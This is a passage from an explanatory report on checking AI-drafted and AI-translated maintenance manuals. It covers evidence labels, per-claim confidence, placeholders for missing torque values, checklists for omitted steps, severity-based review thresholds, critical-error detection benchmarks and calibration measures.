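| It is safe to remove the bolts below 0.5 bar | The current specification gives this limit for opening the cover | Supported |
| The cover has four bolts | The drawing shows six | Contradicted |
| The bolts need a torque of 25 Nm | No document gives a torque for them | Without evidence |

When a draft contradicts a drawing, an engineer should decide which is correct, because the drawing may be out of date. A claim without evidence may also be true, but nobody should publish it until someone has found or created evidence for it.

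Some evidence supports a claim only in part. For example, a specification might give 25 Nm for an earlier version of the cover. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that experts rate the support for a statement as direct, partial, absent or contradictory. The proposal is for safety analyses of medical devices and has not yet been tested. Each statement would be recorded with its sources, its assumptions and the reviewer's decision, so that the affected statements return to review when a requirement changes. A manual could use the same record, with partial support treated as absent until an engineer confirms that the evidence applies.

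Evidence can also come from the wrong task. Rogers and colleagues note that writers often base maintenance procedures on the factory's assembly instructions. In one of their examples, a mechanic replaced a single part, but the manual offered only the long test of the entire system used when building the aircraft. Each statement in that test was technically correct, so the reviewer should ask whether the evidence covers the job the technician is doing.

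The order of the steps is also a claim, and models are not very reliable at getting it right. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the shuffled steps of everyday procedures from wikiHow. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, restored the original order in 63.0% of cases overall, but in only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. Some of the orders that differed from the original may also have worked. *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models* (D'Souza, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by calculating the order from recorded constraints, such as a motor having to go in before the bolts that secure it. If the constraints allow several orders, the software flags the steps for the reviewer.

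Illustrations need the same check, because checking only the sentences would miss a wrong picture. Rogers and colleagues cite a fatal crash of a Beechcraft 1900D in 2003. Mechanics had replaced a cable in the elevator trim, which helps hold the aircraft's nose at the right angle, and the trim then worked in reverse. Investigators blamed the faulty replacement and an inadequate test afterwards, and listed the manual's wrong picture of the trim drum as a contributing factor.

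Software can compare numbers and part names exactly, but judging whether a paragraph supports a claim usually takes a language model, which can be wrong. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) describes models trained to find sections of a software bug summary that the original report did not support. The best model scored 0.83 out of 1 on a combined measure of recall and precision. That is good enough to help a reviewer, but the model still misses some unsupported sections and flags some supported ones, and it had only one source document to search for each summary.

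### Confidence in a single claim

When no document confirms or refutes a claim, software can still measure the model's confidence in it. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) explains that a single score for a long text cannot show which claims are wrong. *SeSE* (2025) describes one way to score each claim separately using semantic entropy, which measures how much answers differ in meaning. The software generates several questions that the claim would answer, then prompts the model with them. For the cover bolts, one question might be "What torque do the cover bolts need?" Answers of 10, 25 and 40 Nm would suggest that the model had guessed.

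*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) combines agreement between samples with a measure of faithfulness within each sample. *LoVeC* (2025) and *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead train the model to write a confidence figure beside each claim as it drafts. This takes less compute because it needs no repeated questions, so it would suit a manual with thousands of claims.

A confident claim can still lack evidence. The torque for a new machine's cover bolts cannot be in a model's training data, but the model may answer 25 Nm every time because that is a common torque for steel bolts of that size. Confidence can help reviewers decide which unsupported claims to investigate first, but all of them should still be labelled unsupported.

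### Leaving a missing torque blank

When the data contain no torque, the model should leave a visible blank:

> Tighten the bolts to [TORQUE MISSING: ask design engineering].

A reviewer who reads "25 Nm" has no reason to suspect that the model invented it. "Tighten the bolts securely" is little better, because it hides the missing value and leaves the technician to choose a torque. If the model leaves a blank for the torque, the reviewer can see what to ask, and software can refuse to publish the manual until someone has filled it in.

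D'Souza and colleagues built a prototype that works in a similar way. It stores part names, quantities, materials and torques in a structured record, and gives the language model only the data for the step it is writing. The model must copy any torque exactly and add no facts. If a part's name contains "bolt", "screw" or "nut" and the record has no torque for it, the software raises a flag. The software cannot export the manual as a PDF until a person has resolved every required flag.

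The demonstration used one assembly of six parts. The model correctly wrote that the four bolts needed 2.5 Nm, but the record contained that value, so the run did not test the missing-torque flag. The software wrongly attached an electrical warning to a metal motor bracket because the part's name contained "motor". Rules based on names could also fail to flag a threaded stud that needs a torque value. It would be safer to record which parts are fasteners and require a torque value for each, whatever their names.

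A reviewer who finds 50 blanks the day before a deadline may be tempted to fill in typical values, which would only replace the model's guesses with a person's. The software should require a source for every value someone enters. If a blank reaches a technician by mistake, the technician can at least see that something is missing and stop.

### Errors in procedures that AI wrote or revised

Even a system for household furniture relies on people to correct the model's work. *AssemblyLens* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to turn illustrated furniture manuals into text for blind and low-vision people. When the model could not find a part in the drawings, it gave its prediction a low confidence score, and the software flagged the part for a person to check. People also reviewed and corrected the generated text.

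Rahmani and colleagues also asked models to write whole procedures from a stated goal, and counted the critical failures. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) defines these as omissions, contradictions, vague instructions or other faults serious enough to prevent the reader from reaching the goal. An automatic judge found at least one in 7.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's procedures. This figure is approximate, because the judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on only 82.5% of a test set. The tasks were everyday ones that may have appeared in the model's training data.

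Unsupported numbers are a particular concern. In *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025), experts rated GPT-4o's answers to 100 questions about operating equipment at 4.14 out of 5 on average, but found several critical errors in safety-related settings. A specialised assistant scored 4.58 and made fewer such errors. GPT-4o is now old, but an average rating can hide dangerous mistakes in any model's answers.

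Giving a model source documents seems to help, although the evidence is mixed. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, 62 health professionals rated medication instructions. A small model's median score rose from 66.5 to 79.9 when it had access to patient leaflets, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Revising an existing text can also introduce errors. *Expert in the Loop* (Nieminen, 2025) describes a small model trained at the Swedish aircraft maker Saab to help technical writers with tasks such as rewriting maintenance text in Simplified Technical English. Six experts preferred the trained model's output to the original model's in 68% of 66 evaluations. But one output from the trained model omitted a section on recommended torque values, and one from the original model included instructions to install items that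 were not in the source.

A revision may affect other steps in the procedure. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 149 changes that scientists had made to published laboratory procedures. A correct answer had to account for earlier choices and later steps. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the marks, and eight other models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. After any revision, the software should check the claims that depend on the changed step as well as the step itself.

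### What users ask to have corrected in human-written manuals

Manuals written by people also contain errors. Rogers and colleagues analysed 467 change requests, containing 879 separate changes, from two manufacturers of business jets and two of commercial aircraft. Such a request typically starts when a mechanic runs into a problem while following a procedure. On average across the manufacturers, 50.7% of the changes were additions, 39.8% were revisions and 9.5% were deletions.

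| Subject of the request | Share of all requests | Requests to add something |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in a procedure | 30.6% | 21.6% |
| Clarity of wording | 22.0% | 13.0% |
| Incorrect information in a step | 10.5% | 0.1% |
| Checks and tests | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Cautions and warnings | 2.5% | 2.4% |

Another 16.5% concerned technical details such as tools, parts and tolerances, and 8.1% concerned illustrations. Rogers and colleagues suggest technical errors were fairly uncommon because writers and engineers check drafts for correctness, though mechanics do not test them before publication.

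These figures are shares of requests, so they do not measure errors per page and cannot be compared directly with the failure rates of AI drafts. They are also incomplete, because about half of mechanics in an earlier survey said they reported errors only occasionally, rarely or never, and manufacturers filter the reports they receive. Still, about half of the requests were for additions, and checking the claims already in a draft would miss most of these gaps.

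### Finding missing steps

Language models seem to omit information more often than they invent it. *AI in Home Care* tested three older systems on ten caregiving scenarios. Each system left out relevant information, such as how caregivers can avoid injuring themselves when moving a patient, in six to eight scenarios and gave incorrect information in none to two. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, GPT-5, a newer model, answered questions about research papers with 67 omissions compared with expert answers and no fabrications. Many of the omissions were minor differences in focus, but those about research methods were more serious.

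Asking a model to look for gaps is not enough. Rahmani and colleagues gave models a procedure with one step removed, marked the gap and offered four possible steps to fill it. The best model chose correctly 78.2% of the time. A model checking a real draft would have a harder task, because it would not be told whether anything was missing.

People may overlook omissions too. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compared 132 drafts that clinicians used with 1,438 that they discarded. The used drafts had fewer errors overall, but they failed to refer the patient for further care 1.1 percentage points more often. That difference amounts to one or two messages, so it could be due to chance.

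A checklist gives the reviewer something to compare the draft with. Someone should prepare it from the engineering data before the model starts writing, since a list drawn from the draft would have the same gaps. For the filter replacement, it might look like this:

| Required item | Where the requirement comes from | Status in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the pressure to fall below 0.5 bar | Risk analysis | Present |
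| Fit a new seal | Parts list | Missing |
| Tighten the bolts to the specified torque | Design rule for fasteners | Value missing |
| Test for leaks | Test specification | Missing |

The software can then insert a placeholder where each missing step belongs. Without the checklist, a reviewer could correct the number of bolts, find the right torque and still approve a procedure that omits the new seal and the leak test.

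The same checklist is useful when a model simplifies an existing manual. *Evaluation of large language models in generating and optimizing educational materials*, which covered home oxygen therapy for newborns, warns that a model told only to use simple language often deletes content. It recommends having models revise approved texts instead of drafting from scratch, and telling them what they must not omit. A publisher can test its checklist by deleting a necessary step from a correct procedure, as *LabCompiler* (2026) does to test systems that repair laboratory instructions.

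A checklist can only contain what its writers know. Rogers and colleagues describe procedures that mechanics could not follow because another part of the aircraft was in the way, or because the manual named the wrong access panel. An engineer working from drawings may not foresee that a part will be in the way. A mechanic should try drafts of the most dangerous procedures on the real equipment before publication.

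## Telling dangerous errors from likely ones

A publisher deciding which procedures most need a trial on real equipment has to judge severity, the harm an error would do if it reached the technician. A model's confidence is a poor measure of severity. A model may give similar probabilities to two adjectives for the finish of a machine's cover when either would be harmless. It may also drop the "not" from "Do not open the bleed valve" while giving every word a high probability, and a technician who follows that instruction could die.

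### A threshold based on cost

A simple decision rule takes both likelihood and severity into account. The AI should flag a passage when

p × H > c

where p is the probability that the passage contains an error, H is the average cost of the harm if the error gets into print, and c is the cost of a review. Dividing both sides by H gives the threshold, c / H.

Suppose a review costs 2 euros and an error in the bleed-valve instruction would cost 100,000 euros on average. That average includes cases where the technician notices the mistake, so it could represent a 5% chance of an injury costing 2 million euros. The AI should then flag the sentence unless the chance of an error is below 2 / 100,000, or one in 50,000.

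The table applies the rule to three passages, again with invented numbers.

| Passage | Chance of error | Cost if wrong | Expected cost | Worth a 2-euro review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adjective for the cover's finish | 20% | 1 euro | 0.20 euros | No |
| The order number of a filter | 2% | 500 euros | 10 euros | Yes |
| "Do not open the bleed valve ..." | 0.1% | 100,000 euros | 100 euros | Yes |

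The passage most likely to be wrong is the only one that doesn't need a review.

The rule assumes that the reviewer finds every error. If the reviewer finds only half, a review prevents half the harm and the threshold doubles to 0.004%. That makes little practical difference, because a model that is right 99.99% of the time has an error rate of 0.01%, still well above the threshold. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 50,000 (0.002%), a publisher would have to check about 150,000 similar passages and find no errors.

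Some kinds of text therefore need review however confident the model is. Its confidence can still determine the order in which a reviewer reads them, and whether anyone reads the passages where an error would be harmless.

### The objection that harm has no price

Many people would object to putting a price on an injury or a death. A publisher short of money could also lower H until the review fits the budget.

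Risk managers often avoid the problem by sorting harms into a few severity classes and setting a requirement for each class. For a manual, the classes might look like this:

| Severity class | Example of an error | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Death or permanent injury | "Not" missing from the bleed-valve instruction | Always review |
| Injury that heals | Wrong gloves for a hot surface | Always review |
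| Damage to equipment | Wrong lubricant | Review above a 1% chance of error |
| Inconvenience | Odd adjective in a description | Review if time allows |

The classes still imply prices. If a review costs 2 euros, setting the threshold at 1% means valuing damage to equipment at 200 euros. But the publisher sets the threshold once, before anyone knows how many passages it will affect, and an engineer or an auditor can challenge it.

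For the most serious class, the exact cost assigned to an injury, H, hardly matters. The threshold would be 0.02% if H were 10,000 euros and 0.00002% if it were 10 million. A publisher would struggle to show that a model's confidence is reliable at either level, so people who disagree about H by a factor of a thousand can still agree that someone must read the sentence.

### Severity in translation-error schemes

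Translation companies already grade errors by severity, mostly to score finished work. A common scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), records each error's type separately from its severity. W3C's *MQM Terminology* describes severity levels from neutral to critical. *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, a glossary entry by the translation software company Localazy, assigns 0 penalty points to a neutral error, 1 to a minor one, 5 to a major one, and either 25 points or an automatic fail to a critical one.

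The automatic fail is better for manuals. Under the points system, a critical error such as a missing "not" counts only as much as 25 minor slips such as clumsy phrases. In the cost example, a mistake in the bleed-valve instruction was 100,000 times as expensive as a badly chosen adjective.

Severity also depends on where an error occurs. Transius, a centre at the University of Geneva, notes in its assessment framework that a punctuation error can have a critical effect in a sensitive segment and no significant effect elsewhere. In a German manual, a lost decimal comma turns 2,5 bar into 25 bar. Software that assigns severity by error type alone would give that mistake the same severity as a missing comma in the foreword.

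Severe errors can be hard to spot. In *SynCED-EnDe 2025*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2025) had GPT-4o rate 1,000 English–German sentence pairs from 1 to 5 on several scales, including severity and obviousness. The obviousness ratings were largely independent of severity. These ratings come from a model rather than from people affected by the errors, but they are consistent with Martindale and Carpuat's observation that readers overlooked fluent mistranslations.

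The same dataset has a risk score that combines severity (S) with how far the meaning has drifted from the original (A):

Risk = 0.6 S + 0.4 A

An error with the highest severity and the smallest drift scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, the same as an error with medium severity and a large drift (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4). A changed digit in a pressure limit could have the highest severity and the smallest drift, so a publisher should use the severity rating by itself. The score also omits the probability of an error, which the decision rule requires.

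### Categories of critical errors

Ordinary quality scores are not much help in finding dangerous mistakes. *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* (Saadany, Tantawy and Orăsan, 2024) found that common metrics did not penalise critical errors in translations of Arabic posts about mental health. Researchers have therefore made critical-error detection a separate task, in which a system reads the source text and the translation and decides whether the translation contains a critical error.

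WMT's 2021 competition defined five categories, four of which matter for manuals:

- Negation: a translation drops or adds a "not". The category also covers reversed sentiment.
- Numbers: a number, date, time or unit changes.
- Names: the name of a person, place, organisation or product changes or disappears.
- Safety: a translation introduces or removes a risk to health or safety, for example by omitting a warning.

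The fifth is toxicity, such as an insult that was not in the original. Manuals also need a broader category of names, because naming the wrong valve or solvent can be as dangerous as giving a wrong number. Termbase checks can find some of those errors.

### English–German benchmarks

*Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) has the most detailed recent comparison of models on this task. It uses three English–German datasets, whose errors came about in different ways.

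| Dataset | Texts | Origin of the errors | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT21 | Wikipedia comments | Machine translation, judged by three people | 30% |
| WMT22 | News commentary | Planted by software | 5.5% |
| SynCED-EnDe 2025 | Stack Exchange posts and UK government guidance | Planted, mostly by GPT-4o | 50% |

The shares are for the test sentences and come from the counts in *How Small Can You Go?* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of small models.

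The 2026 study compared encoder-only models, such as XLM-R, with general-purpose language models from the GPT-4o, Llama and GPT-OSS families. Encoder-only models turn text into numbers that a classifier can use, and do not write text. The researchers tested the language models with only a short instruction, with eight examples added, with longer prompts written for each family, and with a vote among three runs. They also fine-tuned three of the models on about 171,500 sentence pairs from all three datasets.

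The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The researchers also reported F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows F1 for the sentences with errors.

| Model | WMT21 | WMT22 | SynCED-EnDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R-large, trained | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o, short instruction | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
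| GPT-4o-mini, short instruction | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuned | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.95 |

Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini reached F1 scores of 0.65, 0.91 and 0.94, so a supplier could describe the same detector as mediocre or excellent. F1 also treats missed errors and false alarms alike. A score of 0.65 could mean that a system finds 90% of the errors and about half of its flags are right, or that it finds about half of the errors and 90% of its flags are right. On WMT21, the F1 scores for sentences with and without errors imply that GPT-4o-mini had a recall of about 65%, missing about 105 of 300 errors.

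Chopra and colleagues attribute the higher scores on WMT22 and SynCED-EnDe to clearer cues and less ambiguous labels. That is plausible for SynCED-EnDe. Its creators had GPT-4o change one thing, such as a number or a negation, in translations from the commercial system DeepL, so an error stands out against an otherwise good translation. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.96 on it without fine-tuning and slightly lower after fine-tuning.

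On WMT22, fine-tuning raised GPT-4o-mini from 0.39 to 0.91, which suggests that it learned how the software plants errors. The original competition's results, also measured with the Matthews correlation coefficient, support this (Zerva, Blain and colleagues, 2022, *Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*). The best English–German system trained on planted errors reached 0.964, compared with 0.564 for the best one trained only on ordinary quality ratings. The organisers say the artificial errors follow patterns that a system can learn from enough examples, and they consider the test more realistic without such training. WMT's own baseline systems differed even more, finding 90% of the errors in the development data with such training and 16% without it.

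The share of errors in each dataset also affects F1, but it cannot be the main reason scores differ between datasets, because fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini did very well on WMT22, where errors are rarest. The small models' scores in the companion study also varied by dataset. After fine-tuning, Gemma 3-1B, which runs on a laptop, reached Matthews correlations of 0.38, 0.28 and 0.77.

WMT21 is probably the best guide to errors that a translation system makes by itself, though it consists of Wikipedia comments, which are very different from maintenance instructions. The English–German part of WMT22 contains no negation errors, because the software could insert them only in translations into English. The score of 0.91 is therefore no evidence that a model would notice a missing "not" in a German manual. Current models would probably do better on WMT21 than GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024, but the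 differences between the datasets would still make an average across them hard to interpret.

### Prompts that favour "no error"

The wording of a prompt can also hide errors. In all three longer prompts, Chopra and colleagues told the model to ignore minor matters such as style, and to choose "no error" when uncertain. Ignoring style is sensible, since flags on harmless wording waste the reviewer's time. Telling the model to choose "no error" when uncertain is much riskier, because it removes the flag where the model has doubts.

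A model that chooses "no error" unless an error is more likely than not is applying the decision rule with a threshold of 50%. When a review costs 2 euros, that threshold is right only if a critical error costs 4 euros.

On WMT21, GPT-4o's F1 rose slightly, from 0.55 with the short instruction to 0.57 with the longer prompt, but the published scores imply that its recall fell from about 65% to 54%, while the share of its flags that were correct rose from about 47% to 61%. The longer prompt gave the reviewer over a hundred fewer false alarms but missed about 35 more errors. With the longer prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's F1 fell from 0.55 to 0.17, and its recall fell from over half to roughly a tenth.

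The longer prompts differed from the short one in other ways, such as listing the error categories, so the instruction about uncertainty may not explain the whole drop. A stricter prompt can also help a model that flags too much. Llama 3.1 8B flagged most sentences with the short instruction, and its F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.55 with a stricter one. The fine-tuned scores in the table came from a short instruction without the uncertainty clause.

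For manuals, the prompt should tell the model to flag any doubt about a negation, a number, a name or a safety instruction. Asking for a probability would be even better, because the publisher could then set a different threshold for each severity class.

### Planted errors in real operator manuals

Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, ran a test much closer to this task, using published operator manuals for agricultural machinery from one manufacturer, the Kverneland Group. He trained a small open model, EuroLLM-1.7B, to compare the English text with a translation and report any difference. He then planted 5,332 errors in manuals for rotary rakes and seed drills in 24 languages.

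| Planted error | Example | Found by the trained checker |
|---|---|---|
| Negation removed | "must not be connected" becomes "may be connected" | 98% |
| Condition removed | "after cleaning" disappears | 97% |
| Obligation weakened | "must" becomes "should" | 96% |
| Opposite word | "switch off" becomes "switch on" | 93% |
| Number changed | 30 hours becomes 300 hours | 85% |
| Unit changed | 85 Nm becomes 85 N | 62% |

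Despite its overall rate of 91%, the checker has some serious weaknesses. It never detected the error when "Nm", the unit of torque, became "N". A trained mechanic might, because N is a unit of force. A number ten times too small is harder to notice, since 8.5 Nm looks as reasonable as 85 Nm. The checker detected only 4 to 55% of those errors, depending on the training run. Its training data included numbers doubled, halved or multiplied by 1.5, and it learned to detect those changes better than it learned to compare numbers in general.

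A simple program that compared the numbers and units in both texts found every planted change to them. It also flagged 38% of harmless edits, such as a different way of writing thousands, though better rules for each language could prevent many of these false alarms. Together, the program and the trained checker found 97% of the errors other than removed conditions. A publisher should use such a program to check numbers, whatever other tools it buys.

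The planted errors may have made the checker look more useful than it would be on ordinary translations. It flagged 20 of 500 unaltered Finnish passages, and Oksanen found a real difference in only one of them. In ten cases, the checker misread *tulee*, the normal Finnish word for an obligation, as "should". Oksanen also checked 20 unflagged passages and found a difference in two, one of them caused by a mismatch in the data rather than the translation. He concludes that unflagged passages still need review.

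The study also tested back-translation, in which a model translates the manual back into English so that an English-speaking expert can compare it with the original. Before the model was trained on the manufacturer's manuals, its back-translations revealed 94% of the weakened obligations. Afterwards they revealed only 30%, although the model scored better on standard measures of translation quality. In one case, the Estonian translation had weakened "must" to "should" in a sentence about collecting used oil, and the back-translation restored "must". The model had learned the usual wording of such manuals, so it corrected the error and the expert could not see it.

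### Choosing the text that always needs review

The error categories suggest which passages to put on a mandatory list. Software can search for negations, numbers with units, words such as "must" and "before", names of parts and substances, and warnings. SynCED-EnDe similarly used automatic tagging of names, numbers, negations and safety keywords when collecting its sentences.

The search has to cover both the source text and the translation. If the model dropped a "not", searching the German translation for *nicht* will miss that sentence. Searching the German can, however, reveal a negation that the model added. Keyword lists also miss prohibitions without an obvious negation, such as "avoid", "never" or the "proscribed" that ICAO's technician misread, so a language model should look for other passages that forbid or limit an action.

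A list made only from keywords would be too long, because nearly every page of a maintenance manual has numbers, and many are page references or dimensions that don't affect safety. The machine's risk analysis, in which engineers record how it can injure people, can narrow the list. If the analysis includes trapped pressure as a hazard, every instruction about the bleed valve goes on the list, even those without a number or a "not". A model can propose the links between hazards and sentences, but an engineer should approve any decision to remove a passage from the list.

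Suppose that 2,000 of a manual's 10,000 segments end up on the list. At 2 euros each, reviewing them costs 4,000 euros per language, compared with 20,000 euros for the whole manual. The reviewer should receive them as a separate reading task, because 2,000 extra flags would make it hard to notice the flags that mark a specific doubt.

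## Testing whether flags are calibrated

Outside the passages that always need review, a model's confidence may decide what nobody reads, so a publisher has to know whether the confidence figures are right. Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with the actual share of correct passages. Of all the segments to which a model gives 80%, for example, 80% should be correct. In symbols, for every value q,

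P(correct | confidence = q) = q

Testing whether flags are calibrated requires many segments that experts have already judged. A single segment cannot show whether they are calibrated, because it is either correct or incorrect.

### A reliability table and two scores

Suppose experts checked 2,000 segments of a translated manual and found a critical error in 100. The table, which uses invented numbers, groups the segments by the model's confidence that each contains no critical error.

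| Confidence | Segments | Correct, if calibrated | Actually correct | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 25 | 25% |
| 80% | 85 | 68 | 70 | 82% |
| 98% | 315 | 308.7 | 309 | 98.1% |
| 99.9% | 1,500 | 1,498.5 | 1,496 | 99.7% |

The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of segments in each group:

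ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here the gaps amount to 15, 2, 0.3 and 2.5 segments, so the ECE is 19.8 / 2,000, or about 0.01. That looks excellent, but the model is badly overconfident in the first group, which contains most of the errors. That group has little effect on the ECE because it contains only 5% of the segments.

The Brier score works on single segments. It is the average squared difference between the confidence s and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct segment and 0 for a wrong one:

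Brier = (1/N) × Σ (s − y)²

A wrong segment with 99.9% confidence adds almost a full point to the sum, while a correct one adds almost nothing. The table's score is 0.022, and lower is better.

If a second system gives all 2,000 segments a confidence of 95%, and exactly 95% of them are correct, its ECE is 0 and it is perfectly calibrated. But its scores don't help a reviewer choose which segments to check. A reviewer with time for 100 segments would have to pick them at random and would find about five errors, whereas the 100 segments with the lowest confidence in the table contain 75. The second system's Brier score is 0.048, which is worse than the first's. Both scores look small because errors are rare, so a Brier score means little unless it is compared with that of a system that gives every segment the same confidence.

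*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) separates the method that produces confidence scores from the calibration method that adjusts them afterwards. A publisher could adjust the scores by replacing every "40%" in the table with "25%". The order of the segments would not change, so the reviewer would still read the same 100. Correct figures matter when the publisher sets its threshold by how serious an error would be, because the figure itself then determines whether a segment passes the threshold.

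### Calibration results on translation

Something close to the useless system occurs in practice. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) tested two open models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, on translations from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian. It compared the models' confidence in each token with errors that human annotators had marked.

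| Measure | ECE (Aya23 / Llama3) | F1 for finding errors (Aya23 / Llama3) |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | not applicable | 0.04 / 0.06 |
| Token probability | 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.12 / 0.12 |
| Entropy, rescaled | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.13 / 0.13 |
| Stated confidence per word, as a number | 0.26 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.16 |
| Stated confidence per word, as a phrase | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.10 / 0.17 |

Entropy had by far the best calibration but was poor at detecting errors. The random scores imply that only about one token in 20 was wrong, so a measure can achieve a low ECE by assigning high confidence to almost every token. On Llama3, asking for a phrase such as "fairly certain" was better at detecting errors than entropy was, though the phrases were less well calibrated.

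When Marashian and colleagues asked for confidence as a number, every answer was a multiple of 0.1. A model that answers in tenths cannot distinguish a 1% chance of error from a 0.1% chance, the distinction that matters for dangerous passages. Stated confidence was also almost unrelated to the internal signals, with correlations of at most 0.19, so the two might catch different errors. A publisher could test whether combining them works better than using either alone.

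Where Llama3's confidence was wrong, it was too low. But confidence was far too high in the network-command experiment, and *MSQA* (2026) found the same with factual questions about many cultures in many languages. Most models in that study were right only 20 to 50% of the time when they reported confidence above 90%. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate of them, had an ECE of 0.39. Since the direction of the error depends on the task, a publisher cannot correct it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

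### Errors left at each review budget

For a manual, the important questions are how many critical errors the flags catch, how many flags are right, and how many errors remain in the text that nobody reads. All three can be measured on the 2,000 segments.

Suppose the software flags every segment whose confidence is below 90%. It catches 90 of the 100 critical errors, a recall of 90%. It also flags 95 of the 1,900 correct segments, a false-alarm rate of 5%. The reviewer receives 185 flags, and 90 of them are right, so precision is 49%. The other 1,815 segments still contain 10 critical errors, or about one in 180.

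Moving the threshold changes all of these figures.

| Segments reviewed | Errors found | Share of flags that are right | Errors left | Error rate in unread text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 100 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 75 | 75% | 25 | 1.3% |
| 185 | 90 | 49% | 10 | 0.55% |
| 500 | 96 | 19% | 4 | 0.27% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 0 | none |

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses "coverage" for the share of cases that the system handles without a person, and "selective risk" for the average loss among those cases. In this table, selective risk is the error rate in the last column. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve. Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, but that averages over amounts of review the publisher would never choose. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also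 reports the risk at coverages of 80% and 90%, which is more useful to someone who knows that the reviewer can read a tenth of the manual.

The curve flattens quickly in this example. The first 100 reviews find 75 errors, and the next 400 find 21. The last four errors are in the group the model rated at 99.9%, and finding them all could require reading another 1,500 segments.

A simple formula shows whether a target is realistic before anyone tests a detector. In Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, the smallest share of cases that any method must withhold is

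(μ − α) / (1 − α)

where μ is the error rate before review and α is the acceptable rate in the unread text. With an error rate of 5% and a target of 0.5%, the minimum is 4.5%, or about 90 of the 2,000 segments. Even a perfect detector would have to flag that many. The one in the example flags 185 and still falls slightly short.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. If the manual had only 10 critical errors, the same detector would find nine of them and still raise about 100 false alarms, so only one flag in 12 would be right. A supplier that tests on texts full of errors will therefore report higher precision than its customers will get on texts with fewer errors. Recall and the false-alarm rate do not have this problem if the customer's text and errors resemble those in the test.

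### How many known errors a test needs

A recall of 90% measured on 100 errors is a rough estimate. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of errors missed runs from about 5% to 18%.

Showing that a detector rarely misses anything takes more errors. If it missed 1% of critical errors, the chance of its catching all 300 in a test would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

or just under 5%. Zero misses in about 300 known critical errors therefore supports a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence. More generally, zero misses in n errors supports a miss rate below about 3/n. A single miss in the 300 raises the limit to 1.6%, and the test would then need 473 errors to support 1% again.

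This applies only to errors like those in the test. If 20 of the 300 errors are missing negations, catching all 20 supports only the claim that the miss rate for negations is below 14%. The test set of SynCED-EnDe, an English–German dataset by Chopra and colleagues, contains 100 errors of each of five types, so catching every error of one type would support only a miss rate below 3% for that type.

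### Planted errors, natural errors and expert labels

If one segment in 200 has a critical error, experts would have to read about 60,000 segments to find 300 natural errors. Planting errors in good translations, as GPT-4o did for SynCED-EnDe, takes much less work. In that dataset, a language model checked each test sentence three times before a person verified it.

However, planted errors can be too easy to detect. In the comparison by Chopra and colleagues, GPT-4o did far better on the planted errors in SynCED-EnDe than on the natural errors in WMT21. A good test mixes both kinds in the same text so that the detector cannot recognise planted errors by their setting. It also reports recall separately for each kind. Otherwise, a detector that missed none of 300 planted errors would seem safer than it is.

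Planted errors should also include subtle ones. SynCED-EnDe has an "intricacy" score for this, meant to be high when an error is hard to detect:

Intricacy = 0.35 (6 − O) + 0.20 L + 0.20 C + 0.25 A

O stands for obviousness, L for how widely the error spreads through the sentence, C for how much context a reader needs, and A for how much the meaning has changed. O is rated from 1 for very obvious errors to 5 for extremely subtle ones, so the largest term in the published formula, (6 − O), lowers the score of subtle errors. A publisher choosing test errors this way should replace (6 − O) with O.

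Natural errors need expert labels, and experts disagree. WMT21 used a majority vote of three annotators, so an error that only one of them noticed counted as no error. That may be reasonable for a general benchmark, but in a manual the annotator who objects may be the only one who knows the machine. It would be safer to have at least two experts label the text independently and an engineer settle every segment that any of them marked.

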